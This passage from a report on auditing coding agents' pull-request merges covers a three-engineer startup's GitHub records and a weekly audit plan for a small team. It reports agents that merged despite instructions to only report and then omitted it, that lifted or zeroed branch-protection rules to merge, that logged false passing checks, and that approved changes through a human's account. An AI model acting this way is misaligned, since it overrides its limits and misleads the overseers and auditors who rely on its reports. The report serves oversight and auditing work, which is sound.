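| Time that pull requests wait for a person | No clear fall, since the trial then has no benefit |

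The weekly rereading is the most informative of these for a small team. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found a 4.5% rate of later fixes for agents' merges. At that rate, 50 merges would produce only two or three fixes, too few to tell a good reviewer from a bad one.

Ines should turn the approvals off as soon as one serious fault gets through, and turn them on again only when she and Tom understand why the AI approved it. If the three months pass without a serious fault, they can add another low-risk path and start a new three-month count.

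## Checking from the records that the rules held

A test push shows only that a branch rule works on the day of the test. Someone may have switched the rule off for an hour last month and merged changes that broke it. GitHub keeps enough information about each merge to check afterwards whether it followed the rule. Manji did this for Bashi AI, the fintech startup whose agents used people's accounts, and also tried to find out who actually gave each approval.

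### The company and its data

Bashi AI makes software that reads borrowers' financial documents for credit funds. Prospective clients asked how it protected those documents, so the company began preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an independent examination of how a company protects its customers' data. SOC 2 expects a company to authorise, test and approve its changes, but it doesn't require a second person to review each one. Bashi AI chose to offer second-person reviews as its evidence. Its rule allowed a change into `main` or `production` only through a pull request that had passed a required check and been approved by an account other than the author's.

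The study covers all 786 pull requests merged between 21 July 2026, when the team created the repository, and 16 October. Manji links 657 of them to agents. Of these, 229 have an explicit marker, such as an agent's name in a commit message. The other 428 have no marker but came from the account of Manji, the technical lead.

Manji searched about 2,240 saved transcripts of Claude Code sessions for commands that opened, approved or merged pull requests, to check that agents had opened those 428 and to see who had approved and merged what. A hand check of 30 approvals and merges that Manji had matched to a command found one mistake. The transcripts went back only to 14 September, because Claude Code deletes them after about 30 days, and none came from the engineers' machines.

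All of this evidence comes from one company with three engineers. Manji directed the agents, administered the repository, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper with Claude's help. The other two engineers answered a five-question survey, but Manji is their manager. The counts of approvals and checks are the most reliable part of the study because they come directly from GitHub. The explanations of particular incidents rely partly on a change log that agents helped write and that was wrong at least once.

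### The test, step by step

A merge passes Manji's test if an approval and a passing check both came before it and both applied to the head commit:

1. Find the head commit, the last commit on the pull request when it merged. The new commit that the merge creates on `main` doesn't count.
2. Look for an approval of that exact commit, submitted before the merge by an account other than the author's. Ignore it if GitHub dismissed it or if the same reviewer later submitted a different review.
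3. List every run of the required check on that commit that started before the merge, including attempts that someone later repeated. If there are none, the merge fails.
4. Take the run that started last. It must have succeeded, and it must have finished before the merge.
5. Pass the merge only if it meets the conditions in both step 2 and step 4.

On a protected branch, GitHub should already have blocked any merge that would fail this check. Repeating the check is still useful because it doesn't depend on the protection settings. It also finds merges made while protection was off or into a branch that protection never covered.

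One engineer's account opened a pull request with 922 changed lines and agent markers on all four commits. The required check passed. A script then updated the branch from `main`, which added a new head commit. The other engineer's account approved that commit, the check passed on it too, and about 40 seconds later the lead's account merged the pull request. The rules held for this merge because the approval and the passing check both apply to the commit that was merged.

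Agents at Bashi AI often built a large change as a stack, a chain of pull requests in which each one targets the branch of the one below it instead of `main`. On 14 October an engineer approved all eight pull requests in one stack between 17:05 and 17:15. At 17:16:47 an agent merged the top pull request into the branch of the second, which gave the second a new head commit. Nine seconds later the agent merged the second one too. The engineer had approved only its previous head commit, and the check on the new one didn't start until 17:27:29. The second merge therefore fails both the review requirement and the check requirement, even though the check later passed.

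### Results in three periods

The team tightened its rule in stages. During setup, administrators could merge without an approval. From 28 September the team worked under the rule but suspended enforcement for some merges, and from 3 October enforcement stayed on. The table leaves out 63 merges of a bot's routine library updates.

| Period and destination | Merges | Approved on the head commit | Check passed on the head commit | Both |
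|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, all branches | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| Transition, all branches | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
| Enforcement on, `main` | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 |
| Enforcement on, `production` | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Enforcement on, working branches | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The merges behind the 26% setup figure broke no rule, because none applied to the administrators yet. The check had usually passed, but most of these merges lacked a current approval: 264 had none from another account before the merge, and 22 more had one only for an earlier version.

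In the transition period, 18 merges failed the test. One went into a working branch, which the rule didn't cover. The other 17 went into `main` or `production` and broke the rule. The team approved 13 of those afterwards but never approved the other four.

Once enforcement stayed on, every merge into `main` passed. GitHub's settings are supposed to guarantee this, so the result, which covers only two weeks, mainly confirms that nobody had found a way around them.

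The median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1 hour during setup to 21.7 hours afterwards, while the number of merges a week nearly tripled. Manji doesn't attribute either change to the rule, because the team also changed how it tested and merged in the same weeks.

### Seventy-one approvals with no known decider

For 71 of the 263 merges into `main`, the transcripts show that an agent session submitted the only valid approval, using the lead's account. Without the transcripts, it would look as if a second person had approved every change.

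| Pull request opened from | Valid approval from | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| The lead's account | An engineer's account | 185 |
| One engineer's account | The other engineer's account | 7 |
| An engineer's account | Only the lead's account, through an agent session | 71 |

The team intended to work this way. Manji ran many sessions at once, and one of them handled project management. It reviewed the engineers' pull requests, checked that the tests had passed on the latest version, and submitted the approval. From 28 September to 16 October, the lead's account approved 86 pull requests, excluding the bot's, and a session submitted the approval on each one.

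Manji made the decision for some approvals, which the session only passed on, and left the decision to the session for others. Manji kept no note of which were which, so the number of merges that no person decided on could be anywhere from none to all 71. In 57 of them, the engineer's pull request also carried agent markers, so an agent may have both written and approved a change that GitHub shows as the work of two people.

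The other 192 merges are better evidence of a human decision, but it is unclear how much better. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review, and that the engineer then checks the findings and decides what to post. When asked to rate whether they had read and understood every changed line of agent-built pull requests, this engineer answered 3 out of 5 and the other answered 4. An approval from the first engineer's account therefore means that a person checked an agent's findings and accepted the change. That check is useful, but the person may miss whatever the agent missed.

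Both engineers thought their reviews mattered most when they tested a change against something outside the diff. In one case, a new test had passed on the server but failed three of the five times the first engineer ran it locally. The engineer called the pass "green by luck", and the author fixed the test before the merge.

Data from public projects has the same gap. Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, examined 29,585 pull requests involving coding agents, mostly from mid-2025, and found 54 that a bot account had merged. A person had reviewed 33 of them before the merge. The other 21 had no recorded review, but a person could have set them to merge automatically once the tests passed, and GitHub's record would look the same as if the bot had started the merge itself.

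Chung and Hassan conclude that people still hold nearly all the authority over merging, but the Bashi AI study gives a reason to doubt how far their data supports this. Chung and Hassan used account type and name to tell people from bots, so they would have counted the lead's account in the Bashi AI study as a person. From 28 September, that account made 317 of the 332 merges not made by the bot, and Manji traced 310 of them to an agent session or an agent's script. Nobody knows how many maintainers of public projects let agents use their accounts in the same way.

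The distinction matters for any standard that requires two people. SLSA is a public standard for protecting software against tampering. At its highest level for source code, two "trusted persons" must agree to every change to a protected branch, and SLSA's *Source* defines a trusted person as a human. Bashi AI can't show that its 71 merges meet this requirement. The 185 that began in the lead's account are doubtful too, since agents opened almost all of that account's pull requests and the engineer may have been the only person to look at them. SLSA allows exceptions for a "trusted robot", but only if no person acting alone can influence its identity or code. A coding agent that takes instructions from one developer probably wouldn't qualify.

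GitHub keeps many of the records for its own agent that Bashi AI lacked. Copilot cloud agent's commits credit the requester and, since March 2026, have also contained a permanent link to the session's log, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). GitHub also adds a session identifier to audit entries that result from a session. An investigator can then find out what the agent did and who started it. The session link shows who decided to accept the result only if that person gave their decision in the session.

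By 16 October, 43 of the 71 merges had reached production, where Manji expects an auditor to look. Manji intends to disclose the practice in the company's description of its controls, but no auditor has yet judged whether disclosure is enough.

### What agents did, and who had allowed it

The failed merges and the other incidents at Bashi AI involved very different degrees of permission. People had approved some of the most worrying ones in advance, so it would be wrong to treat them all as agents escaping their limits.

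| Date in 2026 | What agents did | Had a person allowed it? |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August | Merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third during a research task | No, the instructions were to report and take no action |
| 25 September | Lifted the rule for administrators for about two hours and merged nine pull requests | Manji doesn't record who decided |
| 29 September | Set the required number of approvals to zero for ten seconds and merged one pull request | Manji calls it a deliberate exception, but it came before the recorded emergency |
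| 30 September and 1 October | Suspended enforcement for administrators around individual merges | Yes, under a recorded emergency change |
| 1 October | Recorded four merges as having passed a check that they hadn't passed | The emergency covered the merges, but the false entries were a mistake |
| 14 October | Merged seven stacked pull requests in 58 seconds | The team's policy allowed such merges, but the agent planned these itself |

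The research agent is the clearest case of an agent acting against its instructions. Another session had started it as a helper, and it left what it had done out of its report. The team found out from a routine query. No branch rule would have stopped it at the time, because administrators could still merge without an approval. Since 3 October, branch protection has blocked unapproved merges into `main`, but a session told not to merge can still merge a pull request that somebody has approved.

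An agent with an administrator's credentials can suspend the rules that are meant to restrict it. On 25 September one agent session applied the approval rule to administrators, and about an hour later another removed it. None of the ten pull requests merged that day had an approval. From 30 September, while the team was making urgent security repairs, agents' scripts removed enforcement before each merge and restored it straight afterwards. Agent sessions made every change to the protection settings that Manji found in the transcripts.

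The emergency may well have justified those merges, but they still leave a small gap in the company's evidence. Manji expects a SOC 2 auditor to treat an approval given after a recorded emergency differently from no approval at all. SLSA is stricter about what a team can claim. If a change enters a branch while a control is off, even for ten seconds, the team has to restart that control's continuous record. By that standard, Bashi AI could claim continuous enforcement on `main` only from 3 October.

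**The false test results** came from a script that agents used for merging. After someone had rerun a failed job, the script read a summary of all the checks instead of the required check on the head commit. It treated four pull requests as passing and merged them. Three had failed the required check, and the fourth had no run that began before the merge. GitHub didn't block the merges because enforcement was suspended for the repairs.

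The harm was probably small, because the failing test depended on the date and was also failing on `main` that day. The error in the log is more serious for an audit, because anyone who trusted the log would have counted four good merges. The team changed the script to read the one check that counts.

The stacked merges did little harm. The agent merged the upper seven pull requests downwards, one into the next, and six of the seven failed Manji's test. Their checks started 8 to 11 minutes after the merges, and all passed. GitHub didn't block the merges because the targets were working branches, and protection covered only `main` and `production`.

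The combined change, 1,325 lines in 56 files, then had to enter `main` through the eighth pull request. GitHub dismissed the engineer's earlier approval on that pull request because the contents had changed. The engineer approved the new version about half an hour later, the check passed on it, and the merge followed. This followed the team's design, which was to combine work on unprotected branches and review the result at `main`. Similarly, under SLSA an approval applies to one branch, and content that moves to another needs a new review.

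The engineer had already written a separate review of each part, and GitHub's data doesn't show whether they reread the whole combined change before the final approval or relied on those earlier reviews.

### Outdated approvals, written corrections and conditions

Between 28 September and 16 October, GitHub's branch protection dismissed 106 approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests because the head commit had changed. All but one of the 84 received a new approval of the final version before merging. The exception was a release to production during the security repairs, which somebody approved five hours after it was merged.

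This doesn't mean that GitHub stopped 106 bad changes:

| What replaced the approved version | Dismissed approvals |
|---|---|
| An update that brought in the latest `main` | 29 |
| A rebase or force push that removed the approved commit from the pull request | 51 |
| New commits on top of the approved one | 26 |

The third row is the clearest case of someone adding code that the reviewer hadn't seen. The second row also needed a fresh look, because a rebase can hide a change. The first row seldom needs much, and one of the engineers described re-approving an unchanged diff as "close to zero effort".

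Dismissed approvals stay visible in a pull request's history, so anyone who counts approvals from a downloaded list has to remove them first. Otherwise the pull request will seem to have had more valid approvals than it did.

The team's written corrections were much weaker than its branch rules. When an agent did something wrong, Manji often had a rule added to files that later sessions read. Of 45 such corrections from late September and early October, 3 were backed by a technical mechanism, 7 were partly backed by one, and 35 were only text. The exact split is uncertain because a model helped sort the corrections and no second person checked the result, but even a generous recount would leave most of them dependent on the agent reading the file and obeying it.

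Conditions that people wrote into their approvals were not enforced either. On 16 October an engineer approved two pull requests by agents "with one precondition", that somebody fix a figure the software would otherwise have accepted as valid. GitHub has no conditional approvals, so it counted both as full approvals. The lead's account merged both without the fix, and the engineer later opened a separate pull request to repair one of them.

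Those two merges came just after the study period, so they aren't among the 263. They would have passed the test anyway, because it doesn't check what the reviewer wrote. A reviewer who wants something fixed before the merge should request changes and approve only after the fix arrives.

### Which records to keep

Manji ran the test once, for the study, but recommends running it on a schedule. Testing the 786 pull requests took roughly a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, so a small team could test a week's merges in a few minutes.

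The schedule depends on how soon the evidence disappears:

| Record | What it contains | How far back it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation's audit log | Changes to branch protection, merges, and reviews that somebody submitted or dismissed | 180 days |
| Git events in the audit log | Pushes, except those made through the website or the API | 7 days |
| History of an organisation's rulesets | Each change to a ruleset | 180 days |
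| Rule evaluations through the API | Whether each attempt passed, failed or bypassed the rules | Up to a month |
| Claude Code transcripts | The commands that each session ran | About 30 days |

The audit log is most useful for catching rules that were suspended. GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists separate entries for changes to administrator enforcement, the required number of approvals and the required checks. A daily check of the settings page would almost certainly have missed Bashi AI's ten-second change, but the log records that kind of change whenever it happens.

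Only an organisation's owners can read the audit log. Reading it through the API also requires the Enterprise Cloud plan, which Bashi AI didn't have. Owners on other plans can download the log from the website, according to GitHub's *Reviewing the audit log for your organization*.

GitHub's *Managing rulesets for repositories in your organization* describes a ruleset history where an owner can compare versions and restore an old one. The file an owner can download from this history leaves out the bypass list, so the team should record that list separately. Adding a person, team or app to the list can exempt them from every rule in the ruleset.

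The list of rule evaluations shows the account, the branch and the commits before and after each attempt. Viewing it requires only read access under the repository's "Administration" permission, according to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for rule suites*. The list is useful for finding people or apps that often bypass the rules, but less reliable for finding merges made while a rule was weaker. While Bashi AI's script had the required approvals set to zero, a merge without any approval complied with the rule, so it might not appear as a bypass. Manji's test catches that merge because it checks for the approval.

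The team also needs a record of who decided to accept each change, which GitHub doesn't keep. If only people can approve changes, through accounts that no agent can use, the approval serves as that record. If agents can submit approvals for people, the person who decided has to note their name and the session somewhere the agent can't write. Otherwise, an agent could supply both the decision and the approval.

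### A weekly audit for a small team

A week is a sensible interval for the online shop. It is the longest that still catches the git events before they expire, and if Ines and Tom skip one audit, nearly everything else will still be there at the next. They could go through these steps:

1. **List everything that entered `main`.** Compare the branch's history with the list of merged pull requests, so that direct pushes show up as well. When Manji did this, seven direct commits appeared, all from the repository's first two days.
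2. **Run the test on each merge.** Report `main` separately from other branches. A single figure for the whole repository would mix serious failures with merges that no rule covered.
3. **Read the list of changes to the protection settings.** Each should have a reason, a time and a person's name in the team's own notes. A change that nobody can explain deserves attention even if the rule was back within seconds.
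4. **Look at the bypasses.** The repository's "Rule Insights" page lists them, as GitHub's *Managing rulesets for a repository* explains. With the shop's main ruleset, whose bypass list is empty, there should be none.
5. **Ask about a few approvals.** Ines picks three that Tom gave, Tom picks three of hers, and each says what they read and what they left to the tests or to an agent.

The last step takes ten minutes and is the only one that addresses the problem of the 71 approvals. Memory is weak evidence, but a reviewer who doesn't recognise a pull request they supposedly approved on Tuesday has found something that no test on GitHub's data would.

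If a merge fails this check, the next step is to find out whether someone had allowed it. If it was a recorded emergency, a person should review the change within a day or so and note the date from which enforcement is continuous again. If the failure is unexplained, Ines should find out which credential made the merge and withdraw it from any agent that has it before reading the code.

The audit needs its own read-only token. An agent may run the script and summarise the results, but it shouldn't be able to edit the script or the saved reports. Somebody should also compare a few results with GitHub's own pages, because Bashi AI has logged false passes.

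**Only people should be able to change the protection settings.** If a team's plan includes organisation-wide rulesets, the team can put the rules for `main` in one. A repository administrator then can't edit those rules unless they are also an owner or have a specific permission. This helps only if the agents have no access to an owner's login.

In a team of two, the person who changes the rules shouldn't be the only one who checks the changes. Making Tom an owner would let him read the audit log, but it would also let him, and any agent that got hold of his login, change the rules. It is simpler for Ines to download the log each week and send it to him. Tom can compare it with the active rulesets, which he can already see.

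Three days after the study ended, Bashi AI's agents were still using the lead's account. Manji planned to give them their own identity, and to require approval from a human code owner, before the auditor tested the company's controls. Most of Manji's other recommendations, including running the test regularly, are also still untried.
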